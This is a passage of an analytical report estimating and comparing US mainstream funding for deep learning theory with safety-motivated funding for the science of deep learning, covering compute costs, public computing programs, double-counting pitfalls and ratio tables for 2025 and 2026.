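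### From GPU-hours to dollars

Take a language model with 130 million parameters, the largest size in the language-model study of grokking, and train it on 10 billion tokens. That is twice as much text as Olsson's models had read when their induction heads finished forming. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters:

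6 × 130 million × 10 billion = 7.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

An H100, an Nvidia chip common in research clusters, can sustain about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second if it runs at 30% of its peak speed:

7.8 × 10¹⁸ / (3 × 10¹⁴) = 26,000 seconds ≈ 7.2 hours

A study with four versions of the training data and five random starts for each needs 20 runs, or 144 GPU-hours. If measuring the saved copies of the model takes as long as the training, the total is about 290 GPU-hours.

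The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which allocates time on the country's public research computers, valued one "reference GPU unit" for a year at C$1,167.07 in its 2025 competition, including the purchase and running of the machines. Faster chips count as more units. If an H100 counts as 12, it costs about C$1.60 an hour, or US$1.15 at an assumed 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar. This rate covers only costs, and commercial providers usually charge more. The last column of the table assumes $3 an hour in 2026.

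| Experiment | GPU-hours | At the 2025 Canadian cost rate | At an assumed $3 an hour in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grokking run | 2.8 | $3 | $8 |
| 20 runs of a 130-million-parameter model, with measurements | 290 | $330 | $870 |
| One run of a 13-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens | 72,000 | $83,000 | $217,000 |
| 20 runs of the 13-billion-parameter model | 1.4 million | $1.7 million | $4.3 million |

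The run in the third row costs 10,000 times as much as one run of the small model because the model and its training text are each a hundred times larger. At the commercial price, that run costs more than an average NSF grant provides in a year ($192,400). Twenty such runs would use most of a Simons collaboration's annual budget, even at the Canadian rate. Researchers on ordinary grants therefore study small models and must argue separately that their results apply to large ones.

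### Public computers open to theorists

The main US program is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers free time on public and donated computers. NSF reports that its pilot has supported over 800 research projects since 2024 and that the program is now being made permanent. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) reports that NSF awarded it $35 million over five years to set up and run the program's operations center. That money pays for coordination, a portal and user support.

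According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), the federally supported systems had 1,360 H100-type GPUs in January 2026, plus about 900 of the older A100 model. The H100-type GPUs would supply 11.9 million GPU-hours if they ran all year, but NAIRR users get only part of that because the same machines serve other programs. The cloud company Voltage Park says in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) that it is contributing one million H100 hours, about a twelfth of the 11.9 million. Anthropic and OpenAI offer access to their models through NAIRR. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Nvidia's cloud service had paused their contributions.

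NSF's $100 million program of regional hubs will not pay for computers, cloud services or software, under the rules in *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026). NSF's announcement describes the program as expanding access to computing, but groups of universities, states, companies and philanthropies have to raise the money for these resources themselves. NSF expects to make about ten awards of $4 million to $12 million over five years, which will pay for support staff, coordination and training. The first proposals were due on November 4, 2026, so the program supplied no computing to theorists that year.

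New York's $500 million Empire AI consortium already has computers running. University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Beta now fully online* (2026) describes a $40 million machine with 11 times the training capacity of the consortium's first system. More than 300 projects were waiting to use it in August 2026. The consortium broke ground in November on a permanent building for its third phase, which is due to start operating in late summer 2028, according to University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI’s permanent home* (2026).

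The Simons Foundation funds both theory and computing. It contributed $75 million to Empire AI, according to its *Funding Opportunity Available for Empire AI Projects* (2026), more than nine times the $8 million maximum for the first four years of its physics of learning collaboration. It has also offered $6 million for two-year projects that use Empire AI. The foundation's *Utilizing the Full Power of Empire AI Request for Applications* lists mathematics and neuroscience among the eligible fields, but not deep learning theory. Each project must apply machine learning models to a scientific problem and run on several linked computers at once, so a theorist who trains small networks on one GPU would not qualify.

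### Why theory's share goes unrecorded

Application forms classify projects too broadly to identify deep learning theory. ACCESS (2026), the NSF program that allocates time on many of the agency's computers, asks applicants for keywords, a field of science and any supporting grant. NAIRR sorts research into focus areas. The closest one combines AI for scientific discovery with interpretability, security and trust. Empire AI describes its projects by application, such as health care or climate science.

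Published examples do not help much. Of the five projects in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, one identifies agricultural pests, one plans cancer treatment, one tests the security of coding assistants and one measures how well AI systems untie knots. The fifth, the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, lets researchers examine what happens inside large language models. It could support work in the broad scope, but it is a tool for many kinds of research.

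The Digital Research Alliance of Canada awarded 13,673 GPU unit-years in 2025, 31% of what researchers requested. One committee reviews computer science and mathematics together, so the figures don't list theory separately. Many theorists would not apply, because the minimum request is 25 unit-years. That is about 18,000 H100 hours under the assumption above, enough for 63 of the 290-hour studies. Smaller users run their jobs outside the competition when the machines have room, and the totals don't include those jobs.

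An analyst could measure theory's share of NAIRR computing by hand, using the program's published list of projects and allocations. Counting GPU-hours would be better than counting projects, because theory projects tend to be small. If 16 of the 800 projects were theory, they would be 2% of the projects but probably a much smaller part of the computing.

### What safety money buys

Resolution plans to buy tokens for semi-automated reasoning and GPUs for small and medium-sized experiments, and it has ruled out large training runs. It has not published how it will divide its grant between computing and staff.

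If Resolution spent a fifth of its base grant on computing over three years, it would have $7.2 million a year. At $3 an hour, that would buy 2.4 million GPU-hours, or 274 GPUs running all year. Spending the entire conditional $52 million on computing over the same three years would add $17.3 million a year, more than tripling the computing budget. Some of this money would be spent on tokens, so the number of GPUs would be lower.

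Some safety grants provide only computing. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the AI company's service for further training existing models. One suggested topic, close to the science of deep learning, is why training a model on a narrow task sometimes changes its behavior in unrelated ones, and how that effect varies with scale. The credits are less useful for training small networks from scratch, and they are worth less than the same amount in cash because researchers can spend them only with one supplier.

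AI companies disclose little about how much computing they devote to safety. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing it had secured by then to a new alignment team over four years, but it dissolved the team in 2024. If Anthropic spent 0.1% of its computing budget on the science of deep learning, that would come to $17.9 million a year at the rate of the first half of 2026, nearly as much as the $19 million working figure for all safety funders' spending on the field.

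### AI agents in place of research staff

Resolution expects AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps) to do some of the work of researchers, which FTE counts miss. Suppose that a researcher costs w a year and, with model usage costing u, does the work of m researchers. Each researcher's worth of work then costs

(w + u) / m

This is less than w when u is below (m − 1) × w. If agents raised output by half (m = 1.5), usage would save money as long as it cost less than half as much as the researcher. The limit would be $75,000 a year for a doctoral student who costs $150,000 and $300,000 for a researcher who costs $600,000. The same gain in output therefore justifies four times as much spending on usage for the more expensive researcher. Safety nonprofits tend to have more expensive staff than universities.

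If Resolution had 24 people on the science of deep learning, as in the earlier estimate, they would do the work of 36 at m = 1.5. That value of m is hypothetical, and Resolution has not published a measurement. The gain is probably larger for finding and checking proofs than for deciding which theorems would matter to safety. Resolution still lists a critical mass of excellent researchers first among its needs, so it does not seem to expect agents to replace them.

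Mainstream theorists can use agents too, because NAIRR accepts requests for tokens as well as GPU-hours. For both sides, it is safer to count agents' usage costs and leave agents out of FTE totals, since token spending would otherwise be counted twice, once as money and again as staff.

### Whether a ratio is possible

Reasonable assumptions can put either side ahead. If deep learning theory receives 1% of the 11.9 million GPU-hours on NAIRR's H100-type machines, the mainstream side has 119,000 GPU-hours a year. If Resolution spends 20% of its base grant on computing, and two-fifths of that goes to the science of deep learning, it has 960,000, about eight times as many. If theory's share is instead 5% and Resolution spends only 5% on computing, the mainstream side has 595,000 GPU-hours and Resolution has 240,000.

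Both cases leave out university clusters, Empire AI, foreign computers and the AI companies. The companies alone could determine which side has more computing power, since 0.1% of Anthropic's spending on computing would buy about six million GPU-hours at $3 each.

### Computing that a grant has already paid for

A grant's total includes any computing bought with it, so that computing needs no separate entry. Resolution's $160 million, for example, already includes its GPUs and tokens. Antypas (2024) explains in *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* that NAIRR provides infrastructure and does not fund its users' research. If a theorist with an NSF grant also wins time on NAIRR's computers, that time is additional to the grant's total.

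Suppose a theorist has a $200,000 grant, spends $20,000 of it on cloud GPUs, and receives NAIRR time worth $10,000. The project's resources are worth $210,000. Adding both computing amounts to the grant would give $230,000, which counts the cloud bill twice.

One project can also hold two allocations. According to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, NAIRR time can complement time from ACCESS. Both programs ask applicants about existing funding, so an analyst with access to the applications could match each allocation to its grant.

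Adding the value of NAIRR time to the estimate of theory funding as 1% of federal AI spending would count some computing twice, because NSF's AI total includes shared computing and the federal total probably does too. Counting both the $40 million cost of Empire AI's new machine and the value of the hours researchers spend on it would cause the same problem. Reporting public computing in GPU-hours, separately from funding in dollars, avoids both errors.

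## Double counting and other sources of error

An error of $1 million a year matters much more on the safety side than on the mainstream side. It is about 4% of the $25.6 million that US agencies and the Simons Foundation spent on deep learning theory in 2025, assuming theory received 1% of federal AI research money. It is 29% of the safety funders' total for the same year, which is $3.4 million at the midpoint of the estimated range. Assigning money to the wrong side distorts the comparison more than miscounting it on one side, because it changes both totals.

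### Two accounts of the NSF–Simons awards

The largest labeled awards of 2020 have two conflicting totals. According to *Emmanuel Abbé part of team that wins deep-learning research award*, published by EPFL, the Swiss university where Abbé works, NSF and the Simons Foundation gave two teams $10 million to split. NSF announced $10 million for each team. The teams' combined funding is therefore $2 million a year by EPFL's figure and $4 million a year by NSF's.

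In the 2020 call, NSF and the Simons Foundation each budgeted up to $10 million for the two projects together. EPFL's figure matches one funder's share for a single team and NSF's matches both funders' shares, which suggests how the discrepancy arose.

Later payments offer a way to check. If EPFL were right, each team would have received $5 million over five years, half from each funder, or $0.5 million a year from the Simons Foundation. Kindora, a website that lists foundations' grants, shows a Simons payment of $1 million to Berkeley in 2025 for the collaboration. That is twice as much as EPFL's account allows and exactly what NSF's account implies:

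$1 million × 5 years = $5 million per team from the Simons Foundation

$5 million + $5 million from NSF = $10 million per team

$10 million × 2 teams = $20 million

The NSF award record is also consistent with NSF's own account. Grantome, which copies federal grant records, lists $2 million for the Berkeley team in fiscal 2020, on an award running from September 2020 to August 2025. If EPFL's account were right, NSF would have committed 80% of its five-year contribution in the first month. Under NSF's account, the $2 million is two of five annual portions, which is plausible for a continuing grant.

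Neither record is conclusive on its own, because one year's payment could include money left over from another. But Berkeley's press release, carried by BigDATAwire (2020), also says the Berkeley-led program was awarded $10 million. The joint total was almost certainly $20 million, or close to that if the Simons Foundation paid less than its maximum.

| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
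| EPFL | $10 million | Probably one funder's half, for both teams |
| NSF, announcement | $10 million | Both funders, for one team |
| NSF, 2020 call | $20 million | Both funders, for both teams |
| Grantome | $2 million | NSF's fiscal 2020 commitment to Berkeley |
| Kindora | $1 million | The Simons Foundation's 2025 payment to Berkeley |

Using EPFL's figure would lower labeled funding in 2023 from $9 million to $7 million. It would not change the 2026 figure, because both awards had ended by then.

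It is just as easy to overstate the awards. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025), a paper on how networks learn representations, credits the Berkeley collaboration under two award numbers, one from NSF and one from the Simons Foundation. Adding the two awards is correct if each is counted as its funder's $5 million, but attaching the announced $10 million to both would give Berkeley $20 million. Doubling the $15 million for SCALE MoDL, which NSF funded alone, would be a related mistake and would overstate its funding by $5 million a year.

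Grantome's record for the other team, THEORINET, is under Johns Hopkins and lists no amount, so adding up Grantome's entries would count NSF's share as zero. Searching for Simons payments to Johns Hopkins might also miss money, because the foundation paid $825,000 for THEORINET to the University of Pennsylvania in 2025, although Johns Hopkins originally led the project.

### Awards that change number

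A grant can also appear twice because its holder moved to another university. Under the procedure in NSF's *Award Administration*, if both universities agree, the old one reports what it has spent and NSF transfers some or all of the uncommitted balance. NSF deducts that amount from the original award and reissues it at the new university under a new award number. A search then finds two awards, although NSF has added no money.

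Award 2539753, for Jason Lee's work on the theory of deep reinforcement learning, is very probably a transfer of an earlier award from Princeton. Like his CAREER award, it began at Berkeley on July 1, 2025, and has an unusually short period. According to Lee's website, he was previously an associate professor at Princeton.

The original is therefore most likely a Princeton award with the same title, the same investigator and an earlier start. If it was a four-year grant also due to end in September 2026, it began around October 2022. Comparing the amounts would confirm the match, because the Princeton total should have fallen by the sum that moved. The title begins with "Collaborative Research", and the NSF abstract mentions a student program at the University of Washington, so there is probably also a linked award there, unrelated to Lee's move.

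Counting both records of a transferred award raises the mainstream total. If an analyst's copy of the Princeton records predates the move, the two awards could add as much as $882,958 in duplicate money, the sum of their estimated totals at Berkeley. The effect on a whole survey depends on how often theorists move. If 5 of 100 average-sized NSF awards had changed universities, counting both records would inflate a total of $19.2 million a year by up to $1 million. The inflation would usually be smaller because only the uncommitted balance moves.

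A researcher's move does not always create a second record. When little time and money remain on a grant, the old university can keep it and pay the new university from it. Other grants end without being transferred. Lee's Office of Naval Research grant at Princeton University, *Foundations of Deep Learning: SGD and Beyond*, ended on July 19, 2025, less than three weeks after his NSF awards started at Berkeley. It had run its full four-year term, so there is no reason to look for a successor.

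Deleting every repeated title would undercount funding. Columbia University's *Foundations of Deep Learning* describes a joint project on theory, robustness and the brain, for which Columbia received $300,000 from NSF between December 2021 and November 2024. Princeton University's *Foundations of Deep Learning* has the same full title and dates, with Elad Hazan as investigator. These are two universities' shares of one project, so both count toward the total. If Princeton's share was as large as Columbia's, removing it as a duplicate would lower the total by $100,000 a year.

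A transferred award keeps the same investigator and starts when the earlier record ends, whereas linked awards have different investigators and run at the same time.

### Subawards, regrants and repeated announcements

A subaward is part of a grant that the recipient passes on to another institution. NSF has to approve each one and requires a separate budget for it, but the money remains part of the main award's total. Analysts can add up either the main awards or what each institution itself spends, but mixing the two methods counts subawards twice.

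Press releases cause a cruder version of this error. Duke University's *Duke Researchers Join National Effort to Demystify Deep Learning* lists THEORINET's full $10 million, although Duke was one of five universities in the project. If all five published the full amount and an analyst added the announcements, THEORINET would seem to have received $50 million. The same mistake would give the Berkeley team, with eight institutions, $80 million. Totals that large would look suspicious, but a single repeated announcement might not, and it would add $2 million a year.

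One case in DARPA's AI Quantified program is harder to resolve. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (2025) credits one author's support partly to an award whose number, HR00112520041, is labeled with the program's initials. The number differs from Kitware's contract number. It could belong to a third award, in which case the labeled total is too low, or to money that SRI International passed on. If the award is about the size of SRI's, adding it would raise the high labeled total by 4% to 8%, which would be double counting if the money came through SRI.

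Similar names can also cause errors. In 2025 the Simons Foundation paid Berkeley $1 million for the deep learning collaboration and, separately, $3.75 million for the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. The institute covers theoretical computer science in general, though some of its work belongs in the broad scope. For example, one coauthor completed part of *The Features at Convergence Theorem* during the institute's special year on large language models. Counting both payments as labeled theory funding would raise the total from $1 million to $4.75 million.

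On the safety side, Resolution's base grant includes a small regranting budget for outside alignment researchers. Resolution's total already includes this money, so any that goes to a university lab should not be added to the safety total again. The size of the budget is unpublished. If it were 5% of the base grant, or $5.4 million over three years, and 40% of it went to the science of deep learning, counting it twice would add $0.7 million a year, about 4% of the $19 million working figure for 2026.

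A gift to a shared fund can also be counted twice, once in the fund's total and again as the donor's own spending. OpenAI's £5.6 million is part of the Alignment Project's £27 million. Counting it separately would overstate annual funding by about $0.5 million, under the working assumptions for the project's length and the share of it that is deep learning science.

### Announced money that may never arrive

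NSF had obligated only 86% of the estimated totals of Lee's two awards.

The CAREER award is a continuing grant, so NSF may still pay the $74,110 shortfall in a later installment. The reinforcement learning award is a standard grant, which NSF normally funds in full at the start, so its $50,013 shortfall may be permanent.

If all labeled programs fell short by the same 14%, the 2026 range of $4.8 million to $14.1 million would become $4.1 million to $12.1 million. The labeled totals do not include this discount because two awards that probably changed universities are weak evidence for applying it to every program. Cancelled grants would add to the shortfall, because a database may still list the original total after payments stop.

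Private foundations can also pay less than the maximum they offer. Five payments the size of the one to Pennsylvania would total $4.1 million, about $0.9 million less than the Simons Foundation's maximum for THEORINET. The foundation may have paid less than it offered, or paid other partners separately.

Conditional funding makes up a larger part of safety funders' announcements than of mainstream funders'. Using Resolution's $160 million maximum instead of its $108 million base raises every annual figure for the grant by 48%. The matching pledge to Timaeus is smaller, at 7% of the group's recorded funding. Counting conditional money as committed distorts the total more for the side with fewer, larger grants.

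### Papers and people with several funders

Counting papers by funder avoids the need for dollar figures, but it can still count the same paper more than once. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* acknowledges eleven award numbers. Five are for research grants from NSF, the Simons Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, and six are for shared computers. Counting one paper per grant would count this paper five times, even without the computing awards.

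*Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* has a more varied set of funders. One author has support from NSF, DARPA, the Simons Foundation's physics of learning collaboration and a Harvard fund. Coauthors have a Google fellowship and money from the National Institutes of Health. An analyst who checked each funder's output separately would count the paper at least four times. Dividing a total weight of one among each paper's acknowledged funders solves the problem, although an equal division ignores how much each funder paid.

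Overlap between the two sides is harder to see. The annual safety review's entry on *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, used earlier for an author count, includes work from ordinary university groups. One of its 12 publications, on what learning dynamics reveal about generalization in language-model reasoning, has the Berkeley professors Claire Tomlin and Sergey Levine among its authors. Another, on how a chain of internal reasoning steps develops during training, includes the Berkeley professors Jiantao Jiao and Stuart Russell. Russell also founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which receives safety money. The entry lists authors but not their funders.

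Four of the publications come mainly from groups like these, and they account for 23 of the 36 authors. The author count gave 10 to 20 FTEs, depending on whether authors outside Timaeus spent a fifth or half of their time on the subject. Without the 23, it becomes

3 + 10 × 0.2 = 5 FTEs, or 3 + 10 × 0.5 = 8 FTEs

On this measure, the safety side would lose at least half of its people, while the 5 to 12 FTEs removed are only 3% to 7% of the 170 that mainstream US funding supports. The real overlap is smaller, because some of the 23 work in Europe or at companies and were not in the US figure. Reading the acknowledgments of the four papers would settle most cases in an afternoon.

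One researcher can openly hold both kinds of funding. Simon Du, a theorist at the University of Washington, received an AI2050 fellowship in 2024. Schmidt Sciences' *Simon Du 2024 Early Career Fellow* lists the fellowship under the problem of making increasingly capable AI safe, controllable and compatible with human aims. Schmidt Sciences' *Simon Du* also mentions his NSF CAREER award, and the first result it credits him with is a proof about convergence, meaning whether training reaches a solution. His funding can be counted separately because it comes in separate grants, but his working time can't be unless someone divides it.

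### Joint programs

NSF ran its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program with Open Philanthropy, so the program would appear in both a list of NSF programs and a list of safety philanthropy. Suppose that such a program paid out $5 million a year, half from each funder. Entering the full amount on both lists would bring the total to $10 million. The effect on this comparison would be much smaller, because most research on safe systems does not explain how neural networks learn. If a tenth of the money went to research that does, the double-counted amount would be $0.5 million a year.

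NSF's half is also hard to classify. It counts as safety-motivated because the program's stated purpose is safety, but sorting by agency would make it mainstream, since NSF is a government science agency.

AI Forge, a newer joint program of NSF and DARPA, would count as mainstream funding because it exists for national security, although a safety funder might describe its own goals the same way. According to Black Engineer, the program aims to make AI more reliable, predictable and understandable to its operators, and it works closely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body for testing AI. In 2026 it asked universities to describe their capabilities by June 22, but it has no published budget to count yet.

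The same article also describes a project that should not be counted on either side. A team led by the University of Maryland has $7.5 million over five years from the US Army Research Office to study astrocytes, star-shaped brain cells, as a source of models for future AI. The project is neuroscience, and its stated link to AI does not make it theory. Including it would add $1.5 million a year and raise the low labeled total for 2026 by almost a third.

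### Three rules for shared items

Under the motive rule, analysts classify each grant by the funder's stated reason for it. That reason is usually on the grant page, and two people reading the same page will usually agree. The weakness is that funders mention several benefits at once, as DARPA does when it wants guarantees for both military and civilian uses.

The content rule classifies research by its subject, regardless of who funds it. Analysts interested in the knowledge available to safety researchers may prefer it, since a theorem is equally useful whoever paid for it. But much of learning theory can count as safety research if it is described broadly enough. Lerner (2020), in *Penn Researchers Join NSF-Simons Foundation Collaboration on the ‘Foundations of Deep Learning’*, wrote that better understanding would help engineers design networks with better safety and accuracy guarantees.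 If that statement were enough, THEORINET's $2 million a year, more than three times the published funding for Timaeus in 2023, would count as safety funding. A stricter content rule could move Timaeus to the mainstream side, since singular learning theory is a branch of statistics.

The proportional rule splits a shared item among its funders according to how much each contributed. The shares add up to one, so the item is counted only once. The rule can be hard to apply because funders of a joint program may publish only the combined amount.

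An invented university lab shows how far apart the rules can be. It has a professor, a postdoc and two doctoral students, and it spends $500,000 a year on the mathematics of abrupt changes during training:

- An ordinary NSF grant provides $300,000.
- A safety philanthropy provides $100,000.
- A joint safety program, paid for equally by NSF and the philanthropy, provides $100,000.

The lab uses 60% of its budget to develop early warnings of new abilities and 40% to prove results about simplified networks.

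| Rule | Mainstream | Safety-motivated | Mainstream dollars per safety dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder's motive | $300,000 | $200,000 | 1.5 |
| Content | $200,000 | $300,000 | 0.7 |
| Proportional split | $350,000 | $150,000 | 2.3 |
| Error: joint grant on both sides | $400,000 | $200,000 | 2.0 |

Under the motive rule, the whole joint grant counts as safety-motivated because the program exists for safety. The proportional split gives NSF's half to the mainstream side. The content rule follows the 60% and 40% shares and is the only one that makes the safety side larger. The erroneous version adds up to $600,000, which is more than the lab spends. Its ratio falls between two of the legitimate ones, so the error can be caught by comparing the total with actual spending but not by looking at the ratio.

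The same arithmetic applies to headcount. Listing all four researchers on both sides would give a total of eight, while splitting them proportionally assigns 2.8 to the mainstream side and 1.2 to the safety side.

The funding totals in the earlier sections use the motive rule, which matches the definitions of the two sides and can be applied with only public information. Switching to the content rule would move $100,000 a year from mainstream to safety for each lab like this one. Twenty such labs would move $2 million, which is about 8% of the mainstream estimate for 2025, 59% of the safety midpoint for 2025, and 11% of the working safety figure for 2026. Resolution's grant has therefore made the safety total much less sensitive to the choice of rule.

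## The ratio under different definitions

In 2025, mainstream funders spent about $7.50 on deep learning theory for every dollar that safety funders spent on the science of deep learning, counting both ordinary grants and labeled programs. In 2026 the figure is about $1.20. For labeled programs alone, it fell from $2.80 to $0.50. Resolution's grant accounts for most of the fall, and the 2026 estimates are uncertain enough that either side could be the larger funder.

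### The totals behind the ratio

The ratio is annual mainstream spending divided by annual safety-motivated spending. The mainstream totals come from "Programs created to fund deep learning theory" and "Theory paid for from general research budgets". The safety totals come from "What safety funders spend on the science of deep learning" and "Researcher numbers and the AI companies' own teams".

The labeled total for 2025 needs a calculation of its own, because NSF's programs changed over during the year. The two NSF–Simons collaborations ran until August and MFAI's first grants began in September:

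$4 million × 8/12 + $2.83 million × 4/12 + $2 million (Simons physics collaboration) ≈ $5.6 million

The high total adds half a year of SCALE MoDL ($2.5 million), DARPA's two contracts from mid-May ($1.5 million) and an NSF institute ($4 million), which brings it to $13.6 million.

The 2025 estimates for the companies come from multiplying the 90 people on the four safety teams that year by the same shares as before (15%, 25% and 50%) and the same cost of $461,000 per person without stock. The results are $6 million, $10 million and $21 million. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

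| | 2025 low | 2025 middle | 2025 high | 2026 low | 2026 middle | 2026 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled programs | 5.6 | 9.6 | 13.6 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 14.1 |
| Labeled programs plus general budgets | 13.8 | 25.6 | 49.1 | 11.6 | 23 | 49.1 |
| Safety funders | 1.6 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 19 | 41.2 |
| Safety funders plus AI companies | 7.6 | 13.4 | 26.2 | 12.8 | 35 | 82.2 |

The rows with general budgets assume that theory receives 0.5%, 1% or 2% of dedicated federal AI research funding. For 2026, ordinary grants are also reduced by 24% in the low value, to reflect the drop in active NSF awards, and by 12% in the middle value.

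### The ratio table

Each cell gives the middle estimate, followed by the range.

| Mainstream side | Safety side | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled programs only | Safety funders | 2.8 (1.1–8.5) | 0.5 (0.1–2.1) |
| Labeled programs plus general budgets | Safety funders | 7.5 (2.7–31) | 1.2 (0.3–7.2) |
| Labeled programs only | Safety funders and AI companies | 0.7 (0.2–1.8) | 0.3 (0.1–1.1) |
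| Labeled programs plus general budgets | Safety funders and AI companies | 1.9 (0.5–6.5) | 0.7 (0.1–3.8) |

The 2025 cell in the second row works as follows:

Middle: $25.6 million / $3.4 million ≈ 7.5

Lowest: $13.8 million / $5.2 million ≈ 2.7

Highest: $49.1 million / $1.6 million ≈ 31

Each end of a range pairs the lowest value on one side with the highest on the other, so the true ratio is unlikely to be near either end. The $25.6 million leaves out the Simons Foundation's half of the 2020 awards, about $1.3 million for the eight months they ran in 2025. Including it would raise the ratio from 7.5 to 7.9.

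In 2025, mainstream funders outspent safety funders in every combination, even when only labeled programs count. In 2026, all four ranges include 1, so either side may have spent more. Adding the AI companies cuts the 2025 ratio by about three-quarters, because their safety teams probably cost three times as much as everything the safety funders paid for. If stock pay counts, the companies' contribution to the 2026 total rises from $16 million to $44 million, and the ratio in the last cell falls from 0.7 to 0.4.

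The table overstates safety funding relative to mainstream funding in one respect. The safety totals use the broad scope, which includes experiments, while the mainstream totals mostly count theory, since the 1% share was an assumption about theory alone. Under the strict scope, safety funders spent about $1.7 million in 2025 and $9 million a year in 2026. The ratio of mainstream to safety funding is then about 15 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026 with general budgets, or 5.6 and 1.1 for labeled programs. A full comparison under the broad scope would need an estimate of what NSF and others spend on experiments on training and generalization, which would raise the mainstream totals by an unknown amount.

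### What one grant does to the ratio

Funding for the two NSF–Simons collaborations totaled $4 million a year. The $108 million base in Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* comes to $27 million a year over four years or $54 million a year over two, which is 7 to 14 times as much. The 40% assumed to go to the science of deep learning is about 3 to 5 times the collaborations' funding on an annual basis.

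Without the grant to Resolution, the safety funders' 2026 total would be $4.3 million a year instead of $19 million, and the ratio with general budgets would be 5.3 instead of 1.2. This overstates the grant's effect a little, because Timaeus merged into Resolution and would otherwise have needed its own funding. Adding $1.5 million for Timaeus, the middle of its 2025 range, lowers the ratio to 4.0.

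The 2026 ratio also depends on which part of the year is measured. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), dated July 10, reports the grant's announcement as that week's news. Before July, the ratio was probably near 4. The table's 1.2 is based on the rate of spending once the grant is fully under way. If Resolution spends at that rate for only half of 2026, safety funders' actual spending for the calendar year is about $11.5 million and the ratio is 2.0.

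A single award can shift the ratio this much only because safety funding is small and concentrated. Resolution makes up 77% of the safety funders' total, while the mainstream total is spread over perhaps a hundred grants. A second award of similar size would lower the ratio to well below 1, and a delay in Resolution's hiring would raise it again.

### Which assumption matters most

For 2026, the ratio with general budgets is

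R = (4.8 + U) / (q × 108 / L + 4.3)

with all amounts in millions of dollars a year. U is theory funding from ordinary grants, which depends on theory's share of federal AI research. The letter q stands for the share of Resolution's money that goes to the science of deep learning, and L for the number of years the base grant lasts. The middle values are a theory share of 1%, which makes U about 18, a q of 40% and an L of three years. The table changes one of them at a time.

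| Assumption changed | Value | Ratio | Value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory's share of federal AI research | 0.5% | 0.7 | 2% | 2.3 |
| Share of Resolution's money for deep learning science | 20% | 2.0 | 57% | 0.9 |
| Length of Resolution's base grant | Two years | 0.9 | Four years | 1.5 |

Varying theory's share of federal AI research changes the ratio most, by a factor of more than three. Doubling that share would have about the same effect as halving q, since each applies to roughly four-fifths of one side's money. The theory share matters more because less is known about it. Its plausible values span a factor of four, compared with almost three for q and two for the grant's length.

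The two sides spend the same amount if the theory share is about 0.8%, q is 52%, or the grant length is 2.3 years. All three values are plausible, so we can't tell from this estimate which side spends more in 2026.

Resolution's description of its plans gives some reason to prefer a lower q. Resolution intends to prove that training methods such as debate between AI systems converge to a low chance of unsafe behavior, but only under assumptions about how training works. It does not aim to prove this for neural networks themselves. That part of the portfolio falls outside the science of deep learning because it assumes that training behaves a certain way without explaining why. However, Resolution also calls understanding deep learning an unfinished scientific project to which it wants to contribute, and its research directors will have substantial autonomy over what they study.

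The choice of estimate for the Alignment Project affects the ratio much less. Replacing the working figure of $2.3 million with the low or high estimate gives a ratio of 1.3 or 1.0.

If only labeled programs count, theory's share of general budgets drops out of the formula. Resolution's share then matters most of the three. The 2026 ratio is 0.8 if that share is 20% and 0.4 if it is 57%.

### Published ratios in people

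Other published ratios of AI safety research to the rest of AI research mostly show a far larger gap than the table above, because they compare all of AI safety with all of AI.

The best-known ratio by headcount is 300 to 1, from *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay divides a guess of at least 100,000 people working on machine learning by an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers, then rounds the result down from 333. The guess is based on the 30,000 people who attended ICML, a large machine learning conference, in 2021.

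Only the 300 is a count. The same writer counted about 600 technical full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2025, which would bring the ratio to about 170 to 1 if the 100,000 had stayed the same, though the 100,000 has probably grown. The two numbers also use different units, since conference attendance includes students and recruiters, while the 300 are FTEs.

More importantly, most of the 100,000 build or apply AI systems and do no theory. In 2025, US federal and Simons money supported about 170 FTEs in deep learning theory and safety money supported 14 to 25, or 7 to 12 mainstream researchers for each safety researcher. The ratio in dollars for the same year is similar, at 7.5, but the two ratios are not independent, because the 170 comes from dividing the mainstream dollars by an assumed cost per person.

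### Published ratios in papers

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that an estimated 1–3% of AI publications are on safety. Their references lead to two sources. One is *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that covers only three parts of technical safety. The other is the Research Almanac of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which developed its definition of AI safety with CSET's staff. The 1–3% figure therefore summarizes earlier counts and adds no new evidence.

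ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Both put safety at about 2% of all AI research. The number of safety articles more than quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, but the rest of AI research grew quickly too. Safety's share is higher when measured by citations, at about 3.5%, because the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article had 16.

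CSET staff labeled sample articles by hand for the estimate, and ETO used them to build a classifier that automatically sorts English-language AI articles. ETO's *How we define AI safety* defines the field as any research focused on making AI systems work as intended in real conditions with few side effects, which usually includes work on robustness, explainability, bias and generalization to new data.

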